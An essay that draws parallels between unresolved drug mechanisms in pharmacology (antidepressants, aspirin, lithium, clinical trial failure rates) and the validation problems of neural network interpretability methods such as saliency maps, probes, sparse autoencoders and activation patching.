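According to the serotonin theory of depression, depressed people have too little serotonin, and antidepressants restore it. In *The serotonin theory of depression*, Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) examined 17 reviews and large studies and found no consistent support for the theory. Levels of a serotonin breakdown product in the fluid around the brain did not differ between depressed people and others. In a study of 115,257 people, a well-known variant of the gene for the serotonin pump made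 no difference to the odds of depression.

Critics replied that the review's conclusion went too far. *A leaky umbrella has little value*, from 2023, accuses the review of selective reporting and misinterpretation, especially of experiments that lower serotonin by depriving people of tryptophan, which the body uses to make it. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* objects that Moncrieff and colleagues mixed different kinds of study and left out brain imaging that had shown an effect in depressed patients. A result in the review's own table supports the critics: lowering tryptophan did not affect the mood of most healthy volunteers, but it markedly lowered mood in 97 people who had recovered from depression and were taking no drugs. Serotonin may matter to people who are prone to depression even if a shortage does not cause the illness.

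The dispute also concerns what causes depression, and a drug can relieve a condition without correcting its cause. Moncrieff and colleagues therefore weaken one reason for believing that antidepressants work by blocking the pump, but they do not show that blocking it is useless. They note that some researchers attribute the drugs' effects to an amplified placebo effect or a general blunting of emotion.

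TrkB would fill the gap between the pump and mood, since building new connections takes time. *Antidepressant Drugs Transactivate TrkB Neurotrophin Receptors in the Adult Rodent Brain* had reported in 2011 that the drugs activate the receptor without blocking the pumps. Several results since then count against direct binding:

- *Neurotrophin signalling in the human nervous system* recalls earlier tests, built to detect TrkB activation, in which amitriptyline did not activate the receptor. Its authors then tried fluoxetine and imipramine on human nerve cells and again saw nothing. They warn that this result is preliminary, because they did not check whether the cells had taken up the cholesterol that the effect is supposed to require.
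- *Linking Hypothermia and Altered Metabolism with TrkB Activation* found that sedatives with no established use against depression also activate TrkB in mice, as does sleep after sleep deprivation. TrkB activation might then be a by-product of sedation and a slower metabolism.
- *Delayed Fluoxetine Administration Restores Hippocampal Function*, from December 2025, measured three sites on TrkB that change when the receptor is active. Four days of fluoxetine altered none of them in mice recovering from a loss of blood to the brain. These mice were not a model of depression, and the researchers took the tissue the day after the last dose.

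The newest general review, *An Overview of Depression Pathogenesis* (September 2026), has not settled the matter. It draws mostly on rodent studies and calls the evidence for a role of BDNF and TrkB compelling, but notes that their activity falls in some brain regions and rises in others. It still describes a lack of serotonin between nerve cells as a consistent finding, four years after Moncrieff and colleagues denied that it was.

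Pharmacologists can thus answer Scherer's question fairly well for pain, at least in mice. The drugs raise norepinephrine, which acts on identified receptors in or near the spinal cord. For depression, pharmacologists still have only competing accounts of what happens after the drugs block the pump.

### Aspirin and lithium

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody had a good explanation of how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops tissues from making prostaglandins, substances that promote pain, fever and inflammation. Indomethacin, a chemically different painkiller, did the same, which was early support for the hypothesis that both drugs work this way. Aspirin also stops the body from making a related substance that helps blood to clot, so the same mechanism explains why it protects some people against heart attacks. Pharmacologists can't yet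 explain the effects of tricyclics with a single mechanism.

Vane shared a Nobel Prize in 1982 for work that explained how aspirin acts, so Zittrain's date of 1995 for the explanation is too late. In 1995 chemists published a finer detail, the structure of the enzyme after an aspirin-like compound had disabled it. Doctors prescribed aspirin without an explanation for about seventy years, somewhat less than the near-century that London mentions.

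The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed people with mania. He had mistakenly suspected that a poison in patients' urine caused the illness. While testing this idea, he used a lithium salt to dissolve uric acid for injection into guinea pigs and saw the animals become placid. Researchers have since found that lithium blocks several enzymes. The main candidates for its effect on mood are GSK-3, which takes part in many signals inside the cell, and an enzyme that recycles inositol, a raw material for other signals. Nobody has shown which of them, if either, is responsible.

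### The record in numbers

Such gaps are less common among recent drugs. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* counts 49 drugs with an unclear mechanism among the 583 new drugs that the American regulator approved between 2013 and 2023, or 8.4 per cent. That figure excludes older drugs such as metformin, a common diabetes treatment whose workings *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* describes as still unclear. A drug can also count as explained because it has a label such as "enzyme inhibitor", which records what the drug does to a molecule but doesn't prove that this is what helps the patient.

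Most drug hypotheses that are tested in clinical trials do not lead to an approved drug. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) used Citeline's database to follow 10,954 combinations of a drug and a disease from 2014 to 2023. The share that moved on to the next stage was 47.3 per cent in Phase I, 28.0 per cent in Phase II and 55.0 per cent in Phase III, and regulators approved 91.8 per cent of those that reached them. Multiplying these rates gives a combination entering Phase I a 6.7 per cent chance of approval.

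The rate had been 10.4 per cent in a study from 2014 and 7.9 per cent in one from 2021. Part of the fall has little to do with worse hypotheses. Chancellor explains that companies now look for signs of benefit in Phase I and drop weak drugs there, and that they abandon many cancer drugs because too many rivals are competing for the same market. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were unchanged from 2024.

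Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined 25 publications and found that about 90 per cent of drugs entering trials failed in the 1960s and 91 per cent in the 2010s, with a dip to 80 per cent in the 1980s. Their data end in 2017. Several of them belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and they use the figures to argue for such methods, but their recent rates agree with those from industry databases. After half a century of molecular biology, drug developers have far more detailed hypotheses, but a drug that enters trials is no likelier to succeed. Chancellor suggests this is partly because developers took the easy targets first.

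Phase II, which tests the hypothesis about the target in patients, is the hardest stage. Roland reports that 75 per cent of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies passed Phase I, far more than comparable programmes, but that they did no better than those programmes in Phase II. Most of them had used AI to design a molecule for a known target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a similar pattern among about sixty molecules, with 80 to 90 per cent passing Phase I and about 40 per cent passing Phase II. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a better molecule does not make up for a doubtful hypothesis about the target.

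Evidence from human genetics does seem to help in Phase II. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease against databases of genetic findings. A pair had genetic support if variants in the target's gene affected the same disease or a very similar one. They then compared success from Phase I to market:

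relative success = success rate with genetic support / success rate without it

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to reach the market as those without it. If 6 in 100 unsupported programmes reached the market, about 16 in 100 supported ones would. For Mendelian diseases the ratio was 3.7. The benefit appeared mostly in Phases II and III, as one would expect if genetic evidence helps developers choose targets that affect the disease. The size of the genetic effect made no difference to the ratio. A variant that barely changes a person's risk can still point to a protein that a drug affects strongly.

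Most of this genetic support was discovered after the drug programmes had started, so the ratio does not show what happens when companies choose targets by their genetics. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether the evidence predicted later successes and found that Mendelian findings did. Genetic support is also far from a guarantee. Minikel and colleagues found that marketed drugs for type 2 diabetes targeted 4 of 19 genes behind Mendelian forms of diabetes, and only 1 of 217 genes supported solely by genome-wide studies before 2020. Only 4.8 per cent of the pairs in active trials had any genetic support.

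A lack of genetic support does not refute a mechanism. Minikel and colleagues found less genetic support for the targets of drugs that treat symptoms across many diseases. Their examples include the gene for the serotonin pump, and PTGS2, the gene for one of the enzymes that aspirin blocks. Aspirin's mechanism is about as well established as any in medicine, so the finding that variants of the serotonin pump do not cause depression is weak evidence on whether blocking the pump relieves it.

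### Wrong targets and other failures

Developers can also be wrong about why a drug works. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, examined drugs that had reached various stages of clinical testing. *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* gives the number as ten, developed against six proteins. Lin and colleagues used CRISPR, a tool for cutting chosen genes, to remove the supposed targets from cancer cells. The cells kept multiplying, and every drug they tested killed the cells as well as before, so the drugs had to be acting on something else. For one drug, OTS964, a further genetic search found the real target, an enzyme called CDK11 that several types of cancer depend on.

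Earlier studies had concluded that cancer cells needed these proteins, mostly by using other inhibitors or RNA interference, which reduces a gene's output. Both methods can disturb molecules other than the intended one, so the second can lead to the same wrong conclusion as the first. Lin and colleagues worked with cells, and their ten selected drugs are not enough to estimate how common the error is. But their results show that drugs can reach trials in patients based on a hypothesis that a single experiment cleanly removing the target would have refuted.

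A failed trial is harder to interpret than a failed removal. It counts heavily against the mechanism if the drug filled most of the target for long enough in patients with the right disease, and they still did not improve. If the drug filled only half of the target, the hypothesis survives, because the other half kept working. It also survives if the body broke the drug down too fast or the drug never reached the right tissue. Filipova and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of failures to biological reasons, but this figure includes safety problems and poor uptake by the body as well as lack of benefit. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of failures that could count against a mechanism, and the true share is probably well below it.

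A drug can harm patients even when it acts on the intended target. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports that trials were about 1.5 times as likely to stop for safety reasons when the drug acted on a gene in which healthy people rarely carry damaging variants. The body apparently needs such genes, so a drug that blocks one may do what its developers predicted and still be unusable.

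Razuvayevskaya and colleagues trained a language model to sort the reasons sponsors gave for stopping 28,561 trials early. Low enrolment accounted for 37 per cent, disappointing results for 7.6 per cent and safety for 3.4 per cent. These figures cover only trials that stopped early, a small minority of all trials, and leave out those that ran to their planned end and showed no benefit. They therefore do not contradict the 77 per cent, which concerns why drugs fail.

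Trials that stopped because of disappointing results had markedly less genetic support than other trials, as expected if the hypothesis about the drug's target was wrong. Trials that stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic did not, but those that stopped because of low enrolment also had less support. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues had not expected this, since a shortage of volunteers should have nothing to do with biology. They suspect that some sponsors had already lost confidence in the drug and recorded only that too few patients had signed up.

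## What can be learned by observing a network's internal activity

Network designers can record every activation, but they still have to form a hypothesis from those numbers and work out whether it is true or whether their method would have produced a similar result anyway. They test this with controls, which work like the placebo in a drug trial. They apply the same method to something that cannot contain the effect and check whether a similar result appears.

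### Maps of what mattered in the input

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that a network's answer depended on, usually by colouring the pixels of a photograph. The simplest kind uses the same sort of slope that drives training, but takes it with respect to the input instead of the weights. If S(x) is the network's score for the answer "bird" on image x, then

map(x) = slope of S with respect to each pixel of x

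A pixel gets a large value if a small change in its brightness would change the score a lot. The resulting hypothesis is only that the network classified this picture as a bird because of the pixels with large values.

Many such maps look convincing because they outline the bird, which people expect to matter. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output end, and redrew the maps each time. A map that depended on the learned weights should have degraded. The plain slopes passed this test, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed the same however many layers were random. The failed maps closely resembled the output of an edge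 detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network could only guess the labels of new images, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the test depends on the images and the task. Its experiments put more than one object in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided BackProp now passed, because its maps picked out whichever object determined the answer and looked different from those of a random network. The paper also pointed out that nobody knows what the correct map is, so it is hard to say which version of the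 test is right.

Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found that randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the network sees. That conclusion goes too far, because the test rules out only one kind of failure, and a map that changes with the weights may still highlight the wrong pixels.

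### Probes

Saliency maps concern the input, while probes concern the layers in between. To build a probe, researchers run a network on many labelled examples, record the activations at one layer and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. The commonest probe is linear. It multiplies the list of activations, h, by a table of learned numbers, A, adds constants, b, and picks the label with the highest total:

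predicted label = position of the largest entry in Ah + b

Training a probe to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a layer's activity does not change the network. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the hypothesis is that the layer represents that property.

A probe is also a learner, so some of its success may be its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language network, to tag words with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. No rule of grammar connects words to these tags, and a probe can get them right only by memorising them one word at a time. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

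selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate on the real tags, but it learned meaningless tags almost as well, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on meaningless ones, can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

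Control tasks have a weakness too. They rely on the assumption that activations cannot help with random labels, but an activation that identifies the word exactly helps a great deal. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tried a control task on its own probing method, which got 74 per cent of the random tags right, only about 20 points below its score on the real tags. By this measure the method was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite.

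Newer controls test a particular alternative explanation for a probe's high score. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), researchers copied activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run and trained probes to predict which ones would lead to success. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained a second set of probes on them. Position alone cannot explain the results, because all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

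### Information that a network holds but does not use

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long list of things researchers can read from activations. But a network may hold information that does not affect its behaviour.

Hewitt and Liang's random tags show that a probe can read a label from a network's activations even when the network doesn't use that label. They gave each word a random tag, such as "preposition" for "cat", after ELMo had been trained, so ELMo's weights cannot depend on the tags. ELMo's activations still identify the word it is processing, because its own task requires that, and the probe can learn which tag goes with each word. On text it has not seen before, the more powerful probe is right 92.8 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only this figure might wrongly conclude that ELMo sorts words by these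 tags.

A network can encode a real property without using it. Hu and colleagues cite networks that encoded linguistic properties their training task did not require, and a study in which a probe's accuracy did not track how much the property mattered to the network's behaviour. They find the same in people. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how a person will categorise it. Showing that a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention, such as an ablation.

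Pharmacologists face the same problem with markers, measurable signs, such as a substance in the blood, that accompany a disease or a recovery. A correlation between a marker and an outcome can help doctors predict which patients will do badly, but it can't establish that changing the marker will change the outcome, because something else may cause both. After a heart attack, for example, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared such drugs with a placebo. In 1989 its organisers withdrew two of them because, although the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, more patients were dying on them than on the placebo.

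A network has no unmeasured influences such as diet or a second illness, but a strong correlation still does not show which of its activations caused its behaviour. *Position* examined ten interpretability papers, chosen to illustrate the problem. Eight of them wholly or partly treated a good score on some measure of fit as support for a causal claim, without separately stating the assumptions that would justify doing so.

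### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that somebody thought to label. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find candidate features without labels. Looking at single neurons does not work well because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature assigned a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and only a few features active at once.

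A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network that converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, and then rebuilds the original from it:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction that stays fixed after training, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current input. The values of z are never negative. If x̂ is the rebuilt list, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

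The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, so most of the z's end up at zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest z's.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. To name a feature, they showed another language model up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most strongly and asked for a short description, such as "words expressing kindness". A language model then used the description to sort 100 passages, half of which had activated the feature, into those that had and those that hadn't. The share it sorted correctly is the feature's interpretability score. The hypothesis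 is that the network represents kindness and that the feature's direction stands for it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the internal activity of language models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as those from trained models. The scores do measure something, because they fell to about the level of chance when the researchers fed a trained model noise in place of words. Heap and colleagues suspect that much of what the scores measure comes from the text. Any particular concept appears only rarely in ordinary writing, and a random network may preserve this sparse structure.

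The researchers did find one difference between trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented abstract ideas, while in random models they responded to only one or a few words. A feature that responds only to the word "kind" is easy to describe accurately, but it reveals nothing about what the network learned.

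Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They froze some of its parts at random values, or allowed its directions to move only a little from their random starting points. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at isolating a known concept in a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing facts, such as changing the country the model gives for Paris to Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians.

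The results from versions whose directions could move a little are less damaging. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, which leaves room for learning. Versions with fully frozen directions did worse at rebuilding the activations (0.58 of the variance against 0.85) and at editing facts (about 0.6 against 0.73).

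In another test, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well without finding most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests and don't rule out that autoencoders can work.

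### Descriptions in words

Some newer tools describe an activation directly in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them. A natural language autoencoder uses two models. One writes a description of an activation, h, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If ĥ is the rebuilt version, the writer's reward is

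reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Observing a network's internal activity produces a plainly stated hypothesis, for instance that the network is representing a person's stage name at a given point in the text.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether tools that describe a network's activations in words reveal anything beyond the text that went into the network. They took questions from earlier tests of these tools, such as which currency a country uses, and gave them to a language model that saw only the text. On Llama 3, it got 64 per cent right, the same as a tool trained to read activations. On Ministral, it got 68 per cent and the tool 61. The questions therefore could not show that the tools were reading anything from inside the network. Li and colleagues also found that when the model writing the descriptions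 knew things that the network under study did not, it made up answers from its own knowledge.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked descriptions from four natural language autoencoders released by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Another language model, which saw only the descriptions, classified the original text correctly 79 to 86 per cent of the time and picked its true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. But more than three quarters of the individual claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

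A description can be useful and wrong at once because the reward is for rebuilding the activation and does not directly require the description to be correct. The idea that somebody is revealing a real name helps to rebuild the activation even if the description gives the wrong name. When Lek and colleagues trained such autoencoders, claims that the text didn't support became more common as the reconstruction improved. These claims increased more slowly under a different reward, based on the whole range of activations that fit a description. A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the network, which may associate a passage with things the passage never mentions, but this defence does not work for three wrong names.

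Activation oracles have similar problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that the activations often do not contain the answers to the questions used in training, which may teach an oracle to guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words. An oracle may be unable to name a concept that is present, so its failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

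### How far independent analyses agree

If a feature is a real part of a network, two teams that analyse the network separately should both find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. On a much smaller network the figure was 42 per cent, and even when they compared nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features appeared in only one. Some of the features that appeared in only one autoencoder had good descriptions, so a convincing description does not mean that another team will find the same feature.

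The size of the autoencoder also matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 features on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For this pair, they found that 657 of the larger one's features, or 43 per cent, were absent from the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". *Position* summarises their result as about a third.

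Larger autoencoders also combine features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by a larger one, and it split the feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, German, words starting with a capital E and several others. The sparsity penalty encourages this because a single feature for "blue square" incurs a smaller penalty than separate features for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues conclude that no size gives the one correct list of parts, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

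Autoencoders of the same size agreed far better in their experiments, with 94 per cent of features matching. These autoencoders used the original sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose also found to give more agreement than keeping a fixed number of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that with a similar number of active features, the original design left almost no unstable features but explained only 83 per cent of the variance, against 89 per cent for the newer one.

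In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders of the newer design on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer. Removing the unstable features barely affected the network's predictions, and removing far fewer stable ones did much more damage. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although the feature descriptions could still get good interpretability scores. Comparing runs therefore revealed a failure that the interpretability scores did not reveal.

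Taken together, even the unstable features covered much the same subspace, or set of possible directions, in every run, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two surveyors can lay different axes over the same field and still map the same ground. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data in which some of the true features all lay in one plane. A direction that an autoencoder found in that plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, but the plane itself was similar across runs. They add that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

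Pharmacologists disagree about whether antidepressants work through the serotonin pump or TrkB, but they agree that these are separate proteins. Two interpretability teams, however, may agree that a subspace of a network's activations matters and still divide it into different features. A claim about a single feature is therefore less secure than a claim about the subspace that contains it.

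## What can be learned by changing a network's internal activity

Observation alone cannot show which activations a network uses, so researchers also change some of them and check whether the output changes. In an ablation, they remove one part's contribution. In activation patching, they replace it with the same part's contribution on a different input. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations to shift the behaviour in a particular way. Breeding mice that lack a drug's target is roughly like ablation, and giving a patient a dose is roughly like steering. Pharmacologists have no equivalent of patching, because they cannot copy the state of one patient's serotonin pumps into another patient.

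### Removing and replacing parts

Most of these experiments use language models, which predict the next word of a text. Their attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones, and their feed-forward layers process the information at each word. Each head and feed-forward layer adds its result to a running total that all later parts can read. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections between that model's heads and feed-forward layers.

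A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two words' scores determines how many times as likely one is as the other. At a difference of 3.5, the higher-scoring word is about 33 times as likely, since e³·⁵ is about 33. Researchers often use this difference to measure an intervention's effect.

An ablation has to put something in place of the part's contribution. Replacing it with zero can upset calculations that have nothing to do with the task, because later parts may depend on the contribution having its usual size. Wang and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zeros in their study of GPT-2, *Interpretability in the Wild*, so they replaced each contribution with its average over similar sentences. This removes whatever varies from sentence to sentence, such as a name, and keeps the rest. Another option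 is to use the part's contribution on unrelated text. The choice can matter a great deal. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found cases where zeroing a head raised the score of the correct word, although the head had been pushing that score up.

Patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". If Mary does the giving instead, the answer becomes "John". Researchers call the first sentence the clean input and the second the corrupted one. They run the network on the clean input and record its activations, then run it on the corrupted input with one part's activations copied over from the clean run. If the score is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", then

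effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score is 4 on the clean sentence, −2 on the corrupted one and 2.5 on the corrupted one with the patch. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so copying this one part restored three quarters of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. The effects of different parts need not add up to 1, because if one head passes its result to another, patching either may restore most of the difference.

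Patching every part separately takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from slopes, much as training does. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared such estimates with measured effects in five copies of a tiny network that checks brackets. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and were negative in three copies. On Pythia-70m, a small language model, the correlation was 0.05. McCann measured effects on the loss, which training has already brought close to a minimum. The slope there is nearly zero, so a straight line drawn from it poorly predicts the effect of a large change. The estimate may work better for other scores, such as the preference for one name over another, because training has not flattened those in the same way. Averaging the slope over 32 steps between the original and patched values gave a correlation of 0.98 on Pythia-70m but took more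 computation.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model gives the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. They proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

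They traced the responsible heads backwards from the output. At each stage they replaced the signal a head sent along one route with the signal it sent on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the preference for the right name fell. They found three heads near the end of the network, which they called name movers, that attend mostly to the right name and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and still earlier heads detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

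Besides showing that the name mover heads affect the network's output, Wang and colleagues tested whether they copy any name they attend to. They calculated what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

They then replaced all heads outside the circuit with their averages. The remaining heads reached a score difference of 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's. But the feed-forward layers stayed in place, and the model cannot do the task without them, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads contribute.

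If the model discards repeated names, as hypothesised, repeating the right name should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this way of confusing the model without knowing the circuit, and that their analysis doesn't fully explain what the heads do in the new sentences.

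A circuit can score highly without containing everything the network uses. A network might do the same job by two parallel routes, and a circuit with only one of them would still score perfectly. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both equally. It did, approximately, when they removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal would separate the two most, they found one that left a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score of 3.56. A smaller circuit built for comparison, with two of the seven groups missing, came closer to the full model's score than the 26-head circuit did, within 0.1, so matching the model's performance didn't show which circuit was more complete.

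### When the network compensates

Wang and colleagues saw an early sign that the circuit might be incomplete. When they removed all three name movers at once, the preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads, most of which had contributed little before, now did the copying. From this ablation alone, the researchers would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

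Part of the recovery after the name movers are removed has a different explanation. Two heads in GPT-2 small normally suppress the name that the name movers promote. They act on names that the model is already about to predict, so when the prediction weakens, they suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the recovery to these two heads.

Rushing and Nanda found that this self-repair is not peculiar to one task. They replaced the output of single heads in several families of language models, using ordinary text rather than specially built sentences. For each head, they compared what it had added to the correct word's score with how far the score fell without it:

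self-repair = change in score − change in the head's own contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the network did better without the head.

Part of the self-repair comes from a step usually treated as a technicality. Before making its prediction, the network divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may explain about 30 per cent of the self-repair. The amount of self-repair depends on the head, the word and the kind of ablation, so researchers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed percentage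 to every result.

Similar difficulties arise with living things. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song region of the brain disrupted singing at once, but birds recovered after the region was permanently destroyed. Sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the brief experiment made the region look more essential than it was, whereas ablating the name movers made them look less important than they were. A network compensates within a single run, without any change to its weights, while a bird needs time to recover.

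### When a patch creates the effect it seems to find

Researchers also used the circuit to test patching itself. The four heads that steer the name movers send them a signal about which name came first. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) looked for a single direction in the activations that carries this signal. An automatic search found a direction in the feed-forward part of layer 8. Patching it between sentences with the names in opposite orders removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name.

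But Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that layer, and patching the whole layer slightly improved the model's performance, raising its preference for the right name by 8 per cent. One direction within the layer seemed to matter far more than the whole layer.

Makelov and colleagues explain this with a toy network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore always equals x, which comes through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

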